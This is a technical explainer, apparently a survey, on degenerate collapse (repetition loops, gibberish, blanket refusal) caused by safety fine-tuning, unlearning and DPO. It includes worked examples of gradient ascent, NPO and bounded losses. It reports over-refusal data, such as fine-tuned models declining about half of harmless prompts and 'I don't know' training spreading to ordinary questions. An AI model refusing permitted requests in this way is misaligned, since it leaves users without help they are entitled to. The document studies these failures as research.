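# Detecting and Preventing Degenerate Collapse in Safety Fine-Tuning of Language Models

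## What degenerate collapse is and how repetition takes hold

Safety fine-tuning is further training meant to make a language model less likely to produce harmful output. Sometimes this training causes degenerate collapse, a loss of coherent language in which the model repeats itself, writes nonsense, or gives the same stock reply to every prompt. The damage is easy to miss because a model that can't write coherently can't give harmful instructions either, so a test that counts only harmful answers will show an improvement.

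A model that refuses coherently answers a request for help growing a dangerous virus with a sentence such as "I can't help with that", but still explains how vaccines work when the next user asks. In blanket refusal, the model gives the same answer to the virus question but also declines the vaccine question. In a repetition loop, the model gets stuck repeating a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments that it reads and writes), as in "the the the the". Word salad is a string of words that make no sense together. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), which gives an automatic judge instructions for spotting gibberish, includes the example "Purple Monday calculates the refusal of seventeen."

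*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) includes outputs from models trained to suppress hazardous biology and hacking knowledge. Asked how a virus enters a host cell, one model answered "A virus (Ant Ant ) Ant". Another, asked to find the entry point of a short computer program, gave an unrelated "fun fact" about an astronomer in passable English. These are the worst examples, chosen because the outputs had moved furthest from the original model's, but the prompts were harmless and the original model had handled them. A single output can also combine different forms of collapse. In a sample from *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025), a stock refusal ending in "let's switch gears" begins to repeat and then becomes scrambled, producing "let's topic something else".

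A model can fall partway into blanket refusal, declining many harmless requests but not all of them. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026), a model fine-tuned only on harmful prompts declined 46.5% of 100 ordinary instructions and 61.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which superficially resemble unsafe requests. Without fine-tuning, the rates were 3.0% and 6.5%. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) links such false refusals to monotonous training data, in which the prompts vary widely but nearly every answer opens with the same apology. Some developers vary the wording of refusals for this reason. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), for example, draws its refusals from a pool of 100 templates.

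### Probabilities, decoding and training

A language model writes one token at a time. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, the logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Here is an invented vocabulary of three tokens that might follow "The cat sat on the":

| Next token | Logit before fine-tuning | Probability before | Probability after |
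|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 2 | 0.665 | 0.98 |
| sofa | 1 | 0.245 | 0.01 |
| moon | 0 | 0.090 | 0.01 |

Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Before fine-tuning, the loss is 0.41 if the text continues with "mat" and 2.41 if it continues with "moon". Training changes the model's weights in small steps that lower the average loss, and fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. The last column shows the possible effect of fine-tuning on many sentences ending in "mat".

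Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability. It is the sum of −p ln p over all tokens, which falls in this example from 0.83 to 0.11, where zero would mean complete certainty. KL divergence describes how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, the frozen copy from before fine-tuning. Its formula is the sum of p ln(p/q), and with the trained model as p and the reference model as q it comes to 0.33 here. Swapping the two gives 0.72, so the direction matters when comparing figures from different papers. (The broken outputs that McKinney and colleagues print had divergences between 13 and 19.6.)

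A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so before fine-tuning it picks "moon" about 9% of the time. A temperature below 1 first shifts probability toward the likeliest tokens; at 0.5, "mat" rises from 0.665 to 0.87. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p or "nucleus" sampling, which keeps only the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, "mat" and "sofa" remain before fine-tuning. Only "mat" remains afterwards, so top-p sampling picks the same token as greedy decoding.

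Unlearning, one form of safety training, aims to remove the influence of chosen data (the forget set) while keeping performance on other data (the retain set). Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compares three models' answers to a question about an invented novelist. The original model names the right book, a model retrained without the forget set makes up a plausible title, and a collapsed model writes "keen keen keen keen".

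In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. Preference training skips the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its best-known version is direct preference optimization (DPO). Adversarial training searches for inputs that cause harmful behavior and trains the model to respond safely to them.

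### Why repetition feeds itself

Language models fell into repetition loops before safety training was introduced. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the opening of a news story about English-speaking unicorns. Beam search, a decoding method that looks for a continuation with high overall probability, ended up repeating the name of a Mexican university. Unrestricted sampling produced gibberish about Bolivian cattle. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it is repeated. This held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, long or short, and even for phrases sampled at random.

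*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect more carefully, by pasting a sentence up to 100 times into the model's context and recording the probability of each token as the copies accumulated. For example, it compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens, including tokens in strings of random words. Further copies almost always raised it again, until it levelled off near a ceiling. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more likely to begin with, which is a problem for greedy decoding because it produces likely sentences.

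Newer models behave the same way. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, extended the measurement to 200 repetitions on eleven open models. By the end, the typical token had a probability of at least 0.997 in every model. The chance that a loop survives is the product of the chances at each step. If each repetition has a 99% chance of leading to another, the chance of a hundred more is 37%, and if each has a 99.9% chance, it is 90%.

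Top-p sampling can remove the remaining chance of leaving the loop. Once the next token of the loop has a probability of p or more, it is the only candidate left, and Chen and Wang call the position locked. With p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages were locked through the last ten repetitions, depending on the model. Unrestricted sampling locked none, but it reduced looping only slightly. At a temperature of 0.6 with no top-p cut, 53 of 360 structured texts (such as lists and tables) from the model Qwen3-4B still looped to the length limit, compared with 59 under the developers' recommended settings.

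*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) points out that a looping model does not produce the token that ends a text, so it runs on until it hits the length limit. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave sixteen open models short prompts with no topic and no chat formatting. Loops appeared in 1.9% of the outputs from the DeepSeek family and 10.3% of those from Qwen, and over 96% of these loops ran to the limit. These were ordinary released models, so some looping is normal, at least under unusual prompts. A loop is therefore evidence of collapse only if the trained model loops more than its reference model does under the same prompts and decoding settings.

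It is less clear why models learn to repeat themselves. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence immediately; Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, nevertheless attribute the problem to the training text. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the data and loops in the output, and loops became much rarer when they blocked part of the model's attention to repeated words during training. The rival account attributes repetition to induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it.

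The two accounts may be compatible. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites work in which the amount of repetition in the data determines whether induction heads form. An experiment by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, also suggests how even rare repetition in the data could teach a model to loop. They trained a small network on paths through a graph and made one training example in a thousand an endless loop. Early in a path, the loops made no noticeable difference. But once the network had repeated a loop a few times, the probability of repeating it again rose toward 1, because training paths that had already looped usually kept looping.

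### Entering a loop and staying in it

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues better than it explains how one starts. Pipis and colleagues describe one way a loop can start. Suppose that in the training data the correct next step has a probability of 0.7 and a step back to the start has 0.3, but the model cannot distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones. The trained model then splits the 0.7 evenly among those five steps, giving each 0.14, and greedy decoding always chooses the step back, which still has 0.3. Imperfect learning of this kind would explain why OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, loops in 30% of its greedy answers to competition mathematics problems while the larger model that supplied its training examples loops in 4%. Safety training that makes a model worse at distinguishing correct next steps from wrong ones could plausibly cause loops in the same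 way, though Pipis and colleagues did not test that.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the start of a loop from its continuation. The paper studies pruning, in which engineers delete parts of a model so that it needs less compute to run. To count loops, it defines a phrase's coverage as the number of times the phrase occurs, multiplied by its length in tokens and divided by the length of the whole text. A ten-token sentence that occurs twelve times in a 200-token text has a coverage of 0.6. A text counts as degenerate when any phrase of 4 to 16 tokens has a coverage above 0.3, and the share of such texts is the coverage-based repetition rate. This measure catches loops well but doesn't flag word salad or a one-sentence refusal.

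They then generated 1,000 texts with an unpruned Llama model, found where each loop began, and replaced only the first two tokens there, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates. The model generated the rest without further changes. The repetition rate fell from 5.9% to 0.7% under top-p sampling and from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding.

So a loop often depends on one or two choices between nearly equal candidates, and a model about to repeat one sentence for the rest of its output may write a normal paragraph if two tokens are different. Changing those tokens is not a remedy in itself, since nobody can locate the start of a loop without seeing the text that follows. Under greedy decoding, two in five of the texts that had looped also kept looping or entered a new loop.

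Lee and colleagues give an upper bound of R × ρ^ℓ on the probability of a degenerate text, where R is the chance of entering a loop, ρ is the highest chance of staying in it for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps needed to cross the coverage threshold. The bound covers only the first loop a text enters, and a text that escapes one loop can enter another. If R is 0.2 and ℓ is 60, lowering ρ from 0.99 to 0.95 reduces the bound from about 11% to under 1%, whereas halving R only halves it.

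The escape mass keeps ρ below 1. It is the probability on tokens that lead out of the loop and that the decoding rule allows. If the loop token has probability 0.80 and one alternative has 0.12, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps both, and ρ is 0.80/0.92, or 0.87. If training raises the loop token to 0.90, top-p sampling excludes the alternative and ρ is 1. Any training that concentrates probability on fewer tokens can therefore lengthen loops, whatever its purpose. Lee and colleagues showed this for pruning and the fine-tuning that follows it. Extending their result to safety training is an inference, though a natural one.

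### What degenerate collapse is not

Degenerate collapse can happen to one model during a single training run, without any synthetic data. It differs from "model collapse", which usually means the decline of successive models when each one trains on text or images that earlier models generated. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, ranging from any rise in error on real data to the disappearance of rare cases. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume that developers discard all real data after each generation, which developers do not do.

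Schaeffer and colleagues consider loss of diversity the more pressing problem, and it also differs from degenerate collapse. A model with low diversity may answer a hundred requests for a poem with a hundred similar poems, but each is fluent and still fulfills the request. Entropy falls in both conditions, so low entropy alone can't distinguish them. The better test is whether the answer still depends on the request. Blanket refusal is a borderline case because the sentences are fluent but no longer depend on the prompt.

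Fine-tuning can also make a model forget skills. It may lose some arithmetic or most of its French and still write fluent paragraphs that contain wrong answers. A model can also keep its skills but start repeating itself. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, pruning and fine-tuning raised the repetition rate under greedy decoding from 26.6% to about 63%, in a setting where task accuracy and the average loss on ordinary text can remain largely unchanged. Many benchmarks only require a choice among given answers, so a model can pass them without writing enough text for repetition to appear.

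## Why gradient-ascent unlearning collapses and which losses slow it

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the training step to raise the loss again, which is meant to make the model forget the text. It requires only the forget set. Lu and colleagues ran it on Llama-2-7B in 31 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for retraining, but the resulting model answered every forget-set question with gibberish.

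Gradient ascent moves the weights along a new path instead of back along the one they took during training, and nothing guarantees that the new path leads to a model that can still write coherent text. In its survey of gradient-based methods, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) rejects the usual justification for the method, which is that ascent undoes descent.

### A loss with no floor

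Gradient ascent minimizes the average of ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer in the forget set. This average has no minimum, because ln p falls toward minus infinity as p approaches zero, so training never converges.

That would matter less if the steps became smaller along the way, but they become larger. For a single token with probability p, the slope of ln p with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p. Ordinary training climbs this slope, so its steps shrink as p nears 1. Gradient ascent goes down it, and once the token has almost no probability left, the push on its logit has a size close to 1 and stays there. The earlier example of "The cat sat on the" shows the effect. Suppose that "mat" is the word to forget and that each training step changes the three logits directly, with a step size of 1:

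| Steps taken | "mat" | "sofa" | "moon" | Next push on the logit of "mat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 |
| 2 | 0.350 | 0.521 | 0.129 | 0.650 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 0.881 | 0.081 | 0.962 |
| 6 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.016 | 0.999 |

By the sixth step, "mat" has almost no probability left, but the gradient pushing it down is three times as strong as at the start. Most of the lost probability has moved to the most likely alternative. This is called the squeezing effect, and it also occurs in preference training. Entropy has fallen from 0.83 to 0.09, so the model is now almost certain of that alternative. Repetition loops become hard to leave when a model is this certain of its next word.

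A real model can't adjust each logit separately. The weights that produce "mat" here also produce words in millions of other sentences, and every update changes those shared weights. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the loss goes to infinity, the logits also grow without limit. A logit is the product of the final layer's weights and the activations that reach that layer, so if the activations stay bounded, the final weights must grow without limit. If the activations don't stay bounded, the gradients on those weights grow without limit at some steps. A further theorem extends the instability to earlier layers. The proofs cover simple feedforward networks under pure ascent, but Garg and colleagues saw the same growth in language models, where gradient norms reached about 100,000 within 1,000 steps.

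Lu and colleagues object to gradient ascent's target, which is the lowest possible probability for the answers in the forget set. A model that never saw the forget set does not give them that probability, because it can guess some of them from its other training data. In their example about the invented novelist, they measured the log likelihood of each of the three replies under the original model. The correct title scored −0.007, the plausible wrong title −0.998, and "keen keen keen keen" −1.501. Gradient ascent rewards low likelihood, so by this measure the broken reply is the best of the three.

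### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept the direction of gradient ascent but changed the size of its steps. They started from DPO and dropped the preferred answer from each pair, because a forget set contains only answers to avoid. Let r be the probability of such an answer under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. The negative preference optimization (NPO) loss is the average of (2/b) × ln(1 + r^b), where b is a positive constant. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, it can't fall below zero.

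The gradient of the new loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

W = 2r^b / (1 + r^b)

At the start r is 1, so W is 1 and NPO takes the same first step as gradient ascent. Suppose b is 0.1 and the log probability of a 50-token answer has fallen by an average of 1 per token, so that ln r is −50. Then r^b is e^−5, or 0.0067, and W is about 0.013. NPO's gradient on this answer is now little more than 1% of the size of gradient ascent's, while answers whose probability has barely fallen keep a weight near 1.

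The constant b determines how soon the weight falls as the model forgets an answer. With b at 0.01, the same forgotten answer still has a weight of 0.76, and as b approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. The weight never reaches zero, so training keeps making small updates against an answer the model has already forgotten.

Zhang and colleagues proved how much this slows the drift in a model much simpler than a language model, a logistic regression that sorts inputs into two classes. The proof assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that changing the prediction for one hardly affects the prediction for another. Under these assumptions, the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking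 ten times as many steps therefore moves the model roughly ten times as far under gradient ascent, whereas under NPO each tenfold increase eventually adds only about the same fixed distance.

The theorem supports the explanation of why NPO is gentler, but it can't show that NPO is safe. It measures distance by the change in predictions on the forget examples, so it doesn't cover other inputs. Its near-orthogonality assumption also excludes much of the interference that makes collapse a problem, since in a language model a change made for one sentence affects others. Logarithmic divergence is also still unbounded. Zhang and colleagues think that some divergence is perhaps unavoidable in unlearning, and they present NPO as a way to slow it.

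### The 2024 results on invented authors

The main experiment used TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 fictional authors, with 20 questions and answers about each. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them, averaging the results over five random seeds. Because the authors are fictional, the model could not have learned the answers in its earlier training. A second model, trained without the authors to be forgotten, served as the standard for successful unlearning.

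TOFU measures success by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with the retrained one. A high value means the test doesn't detect a difference between them, and Zhang and colleagues counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This measure penalizes gibberish, because the retrained model gives fluent guesses when asked about the authors left out of its training data.

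On the 1% task, the forget quality of gradient ascent peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply. On the larger tasks it stayed below 0.05 and then dropped to a tiny fraction of that. The model's general performance also fell, and its KL divergence from the reference model on the forget set grew extremely fast. Under NPO the divergence grew much more slowly and settled at a moderate level. Some earlier methods had deliberately maximized this divergence, which these results suggest was a mistake. Gradient ascent would have had to be stopped before it collapsed, and the right step to stop at varied between tasks with no obvious pattern.

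NPO was the only approach to pass 0.05 on the 5% task. On the 10% task, only NPO combined with a retain loss, which is ordinary training on the data to keep, passed while keeping most of the model's general performance. This was a large advance in 2024. With a heavier retain loss, Zhang and colleagues could make the model forget 90% of the authors. Training the model to answer "I don't know" avoided gibberish, but the model began to give that reply to common-sense questions.

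### How much a retain loss helps

Gradient difference adds a retain loss to gradient ascent, so each step descends on the retain set and ascends on the forget set. This did not prevent collapse in the TOFU experiments, probably because the retain gradient stays small until performance on the retain set has already degraded, while the forget gradient is at full strength throughout. A retain loss also protects only what its data cover, so a retain set of questions about authors may do little to preserve a model's ability to write a letter.

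The combination worked better with NPO. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved general performance, as expected, but it also improved forget quality, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, which leaves fluent sentences with the wrong names in them, like the answers of a retrained model. At a weight of 5, forgetting became worse again.

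Shankar and colleagues describe a way to balance the two gradients directly. Normalized gradient difference divides each gradient by its length before subtracting one from the other, so that neither dominates merely because it is larger. On TOFU, the model's general performance was 40% higher than with ordinary gradient difference, at a similar level of forgetting.

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) introduced PRISM, a method that removes the part of the forget gradient that points along the retain gradient. If g is the forget gradient and h the retain gradient, the step uses g − (g·h / h·h)h. For a very small step, this leaves the retain loss unchanged. The model scored 49.6 on knowledge it was meant to keep with this correction and 32.6 without it. After 50 steps of further training on the forget set, the scores were 46.6 with the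 correction and 1.3 without it.

### Later tests of NPO

Yan and colleagues also found that NPO can still collapse. They tested a version with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains the model to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly, hoping to make the forgetting harder to reverse. The task, MUSE-Books, requires a model to forget the Harry Potter novels but keep other knowledge of the same domain. The score on retained knowledge fell to nearly zero during training, as it did under gradient ascent.

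The checkpoint they chose for comparison came from before that point and scored 32.8. Fifty more steps of training on the forget set cut its score to 8.7, but after 100 steps the score had risen to 60.7 and much of the forgotten knowledge had come back. Evidently, a checkpoint can pass a test of retained knowledge even when a little more training would make it collapse.

Lu and colleagues used a range of methods to make Llama-2-7B forget 10% of TOFU, then measured the percentage of its answers to the forget-set questions that were gibberish. The last column below gives the word overlap between the model's answers and the correct answers on the retain set, where 1 is a perfect match.

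| Method | Training signal on the forget set | Gibberish | Overlap on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | None, since the data are left out | 0% | 0.92 |
| Gradient ascent | Raise the loss | 100% | 0.00 |
| SCRUB | Move away from the original model's outputs | 45.25% | 0.30 |
| NPO | Raise the loss, with the weight W | 23.58% | 0.32 |
| SCRN | Raise the loss, using curvature to choose the steps | 10.75% | 0.27 |
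| DareU | Avoid answers traceable to the forgotten authors | 4.08% | 0.80 |
| Gradient difference | Raise the loss, with a retain loss | 0% | 0.60 |
| DPO toward "I don't know" | Prefer the stock reply | 0% | 0.80 |

The NPO answers tended to repeat whole sentences, as in "Moreover. It instilled a sense of discipline." SCRUB produced scattered letters and punctuation. The percentages are rough evidence, because the appendix that reports them gives no criterion for gibberish. It also lists no variation between runs for any method, which is hard to believe for SCRUB because its other scores varied widely between runs.

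The figure for NPO contradicts the 2024 results less than it seems to. Lu and colleagues ran NPO without a retain loss and at fifteen times the learning rate that Zhang and colleagues used. But they trained only small add-on matrices (low-rank adapters, or LoRA), which usually need a higher rate, so it is hard to say how much harsher their setting was. The comparison does show that the weight W alone doesn't keep a model fluent under every reasonable choice of settings.

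DareU, their own method, replaces gradient ascent with reinforcement learning. They first train a small classifier to predict which author's data an answer most likely draws on. The language model then writes answers and is rewarded when the classifier does not trace them to an author it should forget. A second term keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to those of the original model. This objective has an end point, an attribution score of zero, and gibberish is not the best way to reach it. The classifier gave "keen keen keen keen" a score of 0.28 and the plausible wrong title 0.006.

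The method can still overshoot. After three passes through the data, the model's overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.27, below the retrained model's 0.38. The method is also slower than gradient ascent, taking nearly eight minutes on this task.

### Bounded losses

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, took a more direct approach by choosing a loss that is bounded above and below. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and that target, which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. It always lies between 0 and ln 2, or about 0.69. JensUn uses the same measure on the retain set, where the target is the original model's output.

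The choice of measure matters most in the first few steps, when the original model gives "No idea" a very low probability q. With a loss based on KL divergence, the total push on the logits is then 2(1 − q), close to its maximum of 2. The retain loss exerts no push because the model hasn't yet moved from the original. Singh and colleagues blame this imbalance for early damage that later training doesn't repair. Under the Jensen-Shannon loss, the push is q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q), or about 0.007 when q is 0.001. It grows as the model learns the new reply and fades as q approaches 1, which gives the retain loss time to take effect.

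They tested the method on 100 questions about little-known historical events, such as the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. A fact counted as remembered if the model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered the question correctly in any of 15 rewordings or when other questions came before it. A second model checked general quality by comparing how the unlearned and original models answered ordinary instructions. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good. MMLU, in the fourth column, is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects.

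| Method | Facts remembered | Win rate | MMLU | Remembered after training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76% | 0.50 | 59.6 | |
| Gradient ascent | 0% | 0.00 | 23.4 | |
| Gradient difference | 2% | 0.22 | 57.5 | 53% |
| NPO | 6% | 0.27 | 57.6 | |
| SimNPO (an NPO variant) | 32% | 0.10 | 57.7 | |
| KL divergence loss | 1% | 0.36 | 58.1 | 51% |
| RMU (scrambles activations) | 12% | 0.37 | 49.6 | 24% |
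| JensUn | 0% | 0.48 | 57.7 | 23% |

The models unlearned with SimNPO and JensUn have the same MMLU score, but in comparisons with the original model, one lost nearly every time and the other was competitive. MMLU doesn't capture this difference because it is multiple choice, so the model doesn't have to write anything. Singh and colleagues attribute the low win rates largely to answers that repeat a single token.

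Gradient difference looks much worse in Singh and colleagues' results than in the table from Lu and colleagues, where it produced no gibberish. Lu and colleagues trained for one pass through the data and checked for gibberish only in answers to the forget-set questions, while Singh and colleagues trained for ten passes and judged responses to ordinary instructions. A method can therefore appear free of collapse if researchers don't test the prompts on which the model breaks.

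The last column shows what happened when Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned models further on the retain set, which contains none of the forgotten answers. Most of what gradient difference had removed came back. JensUn's figure was 23%, about the same as RMU's. When they doubled the original unlearning from 200 to 400 steps, JensUn's figure fell to 3% and its win rate rose slightly to 0.53. The same doubling lowered gradient difference's win rate from 0.22 to 0.15 and did not make it more resistant to the further training. A bounded loss lets unlearning run long enough to make the forgetting last, which may be its most useful property.

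JensUn's forgetting also largely persisted when further training included some of the forgotten facts. After 1,000 steps on the forget sets of two of the five historical topics, the model could answer 15% of the questions on the other three. These results are unusually strong for the field, but Shankar and colleagues, reviewing work through mid-2026, concluded that no family of gradient-based methods matches a model retrained without the data. Singh and colleagues tested only single questions on models of at most 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether their results extend to larger models or long conversations.

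Training a model toward one fixed reply risks making it give that reply to every question. Singh and colleagues checked 4,000 answers to related questions that the model was supposed to keep answering, and found refusals or broken text in 4.2% of them. JensUn did less well at removing everything a model knows about a famous person. The model still answered 6.1% of direct questions about the people it was supposed to forget when there were ten of them, and 16.9% when there were twenty.

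### Bounded weights

Garg and colleagues limit the weight updates and leave the loss of gradient difference without a floor. LoRA adds the product of two small trainable matrices to each frozen weight matrix. They apply a bounded function, either the hyperbolic tangent or a sine, to every entry of that product, so no entry of the update can exceed 1 in size however long ascent continues. They do this only in the feedforward layers, where they saw most of the growth. The method can't be used when training changes the original weights directly, because applying a sine to those weights would overwrite what the model had learned.

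Gradients in the bounded versions stayed between about 10 and 100, while those in the unbounded versions reached 100,000. On the 10% TOFU task with the small model Phi-1.5, the sine version had a forget quality of 0.94 and general performance did not change from before unlearning. Ordinary gradient difference with LoRA had a forget quality near zero and lost almost half of the general performance.

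Garg and colleagues report a gain of about three orders of magnitude over the strongest earlier method, but their own results include a rival with a forget quality of 0.79 and equal general performance, so the real margin is modest. The bound can't fully explain the gain either, because the hyperbolic tangent limits the weights just as strictly and its forget quality was 0.34. Limiting the weights stops runaway growth, but a model can lose a good deal of knowledge before that point. On news articles from the MUSE benchmark, the score for retained knowledge fell from 55.2 to 42.1 with the sine and to 31.4 with the hyperbolic tangent.

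### One request after another

All of these experiments make a model forget only once. A company that receives takedown requests would have to repeat the procedure, each time on a model that earlier rounds had altered. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) simulated this with books from Project Gutenberg in *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning*. They removed ten books one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B, but stopped after six with Mistral-7B because many methods had already collapsed. After each removal, they gave the model 100 tokens from a book and compared its continuation with the book's actual text.

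The damage accumulated, but under gradient ascent and gradient difference, general ability dropped suddenly at some later request, after earlier rounds had looked acceptable. A good result after three requests is therefore weak evidence about the result after five. With Mistral-7B, Dou and colleagues left gradient difference out of their main comparison after the fourth book because the model had collapsed.

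The same thing happened with task vectors, a method that uses no gradient ascent. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on the book, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the model. Each round still moves the weights, and nothing moves them back, even though no loss grows without bound. An unbounded loss is therefore not the only cause of collapse, and a bounded loss may not protect a model from fifty small edits. Neither JensUn nor the bounded adapters were tested this way in the experiments described here.

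Dou and colleagues slowed the damage by changing fewer weights. Their method, a refinement of task vectors, updates only the weights whose gradient on the book being removed exceeds a threshold. When they dropped this restriction, general ability declined faster with every request. NPO avoided the sudden drops. On Llama-3.1-8B, its general scores were consistently lower than the restricted method's. On Mistral-7B they were consistently higher, but the model's continuations stayed nearly as close to the books as they were before unlearning. With every unlearning method they tried, text from books removed earlier sometimes reappeared after a later removal.

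## How penalizing unwanted answers in preference training feeds repetition

Preference training can damage a model for similar reasons, because it also lowers the probability of some answers. Every DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, so half of the update is gradient ascent on the rejected answer's loss. The preferred answer often becomes less likely too, even though training toward it should keep the model coherent.

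### What the DPO loss measures

Let A be the log probability of the preferred answer under the current model minus its log probability under the reference model, and let B be the same difference for the rejected answer. The DPO loss is

−ln σ(β(A − B))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) and β is a positive constant. Only the gap between A and B matters. The loss is the same when A is 0 and B is −20 as when A is −30 and B is −50, although in the second case the preferred answer has become about ten trillion times less likely.

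Both pushes have the strength β(1 − s), where s is σ(β(A − B)). s starts at 0.5 and approaches 1 as A − B grows, so training slowly eases off on pairs the model already separates well. With β at 0.1, A at 0 and B at −20, s is 0.88 and the push is still about a quarter of its original strength, even though the rejected answer is now almost half a billion times less likely than before. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, consider DPO vulnerable when s is between roughly 0.8 and 0.99, because the rejected answer is already unlikely but the push against it is still substantial.

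### Where the probability goes

The squeezing effect, which also appears in unlearning, is strongest when the penalized token was unlikely to begin with. Suppose that a model gives four words these probabilities after "The weather today is", and that training penalizes "awful". Each step moves the logits by one unit of the gradient that lowers the log probability of "awful":

| Steps taken | "nice" | "fine" | "warm" | "awful" |
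|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.140 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.692 | 0.203 | 0.102 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.882 | 0.083 | 0.035 | under 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.977 | 0.017 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |

The first step subtracts 0.99 from the logit of "awful" and adds each other word's probability to its logit: 0.60 for "nice", 0.25 for "fine" and 0.14 for "warm". The unnormalized weight of "nice" therefore grows by a factor of 1.82, that of "fine" by 1.28 and that of "warm" by 1.15. The total weight grows by a factor of 1.58, so only "nice" gains probability. It gains 0.092, of which less than 0.008 comes from "awful" and the rest from "fine" and "warm", two good words that the step was not meant to penalize.

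*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) gives an intuition for why penalizing one token can make the most likely token even more likely. Softmax divides each token's exponentiated logit by the sum over all tokens, so a token's probability falls when that sum rises. The exponential is steepest at the largest logit, so raising that logit is the most efficient way to raise the sum.

Penalizing a likely word has a much milder effect. If the rejected word were "nice", one step would change the four probabilities to 0.45, 0.36, 0.18 and 0.01, and the model would be less certain than before. The effect of the penalty therefore depends on where the rejected answers come from. Answers the model generated itself tend to be likely under that model, but many preference datasets contain answers from people or other models, which may be very unlikely.

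In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) proved two parts of the effect for a simple classifier with fixed inputs to its final layer. A training step that penalizes one label always lowers that label's probability and always raises the probability of whichever other label was most likely. The remaining labels all gain equally if the distribution is flat, but they all lose probability if one label dominates.

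The proof leaves out the preferred answer, which training pushes up. If equal upward and downward pushes act on two tokens after exactly the same text, the terms that cause squeezing cancel. But two answers usually diverge after a few words, and from then on each push acts in a different context. Ren tested whether squeezing still occurs in that case, using a toy model that predicts one of 16 tokens from the previous token. Training on random preferred sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding an equal number of rejected sequences made them more peaked, so the pushes did not cancel overall.

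By the fifth step in the table, top-p sampling at 0.9 would choose "nice" every time, so a model this certain inside a loop would never sample a token that leaves it. Ren shows two repetitive outputs from models trained with DPO. In one, advice about calf exercises turns into a long series of questions beginning "What if it makes you". In the other, the model repeatedly thanks the user for using it.

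### Tracking the missing probability

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they regularly measured the log probability of the preferred and rejected answers, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and strings of random words.

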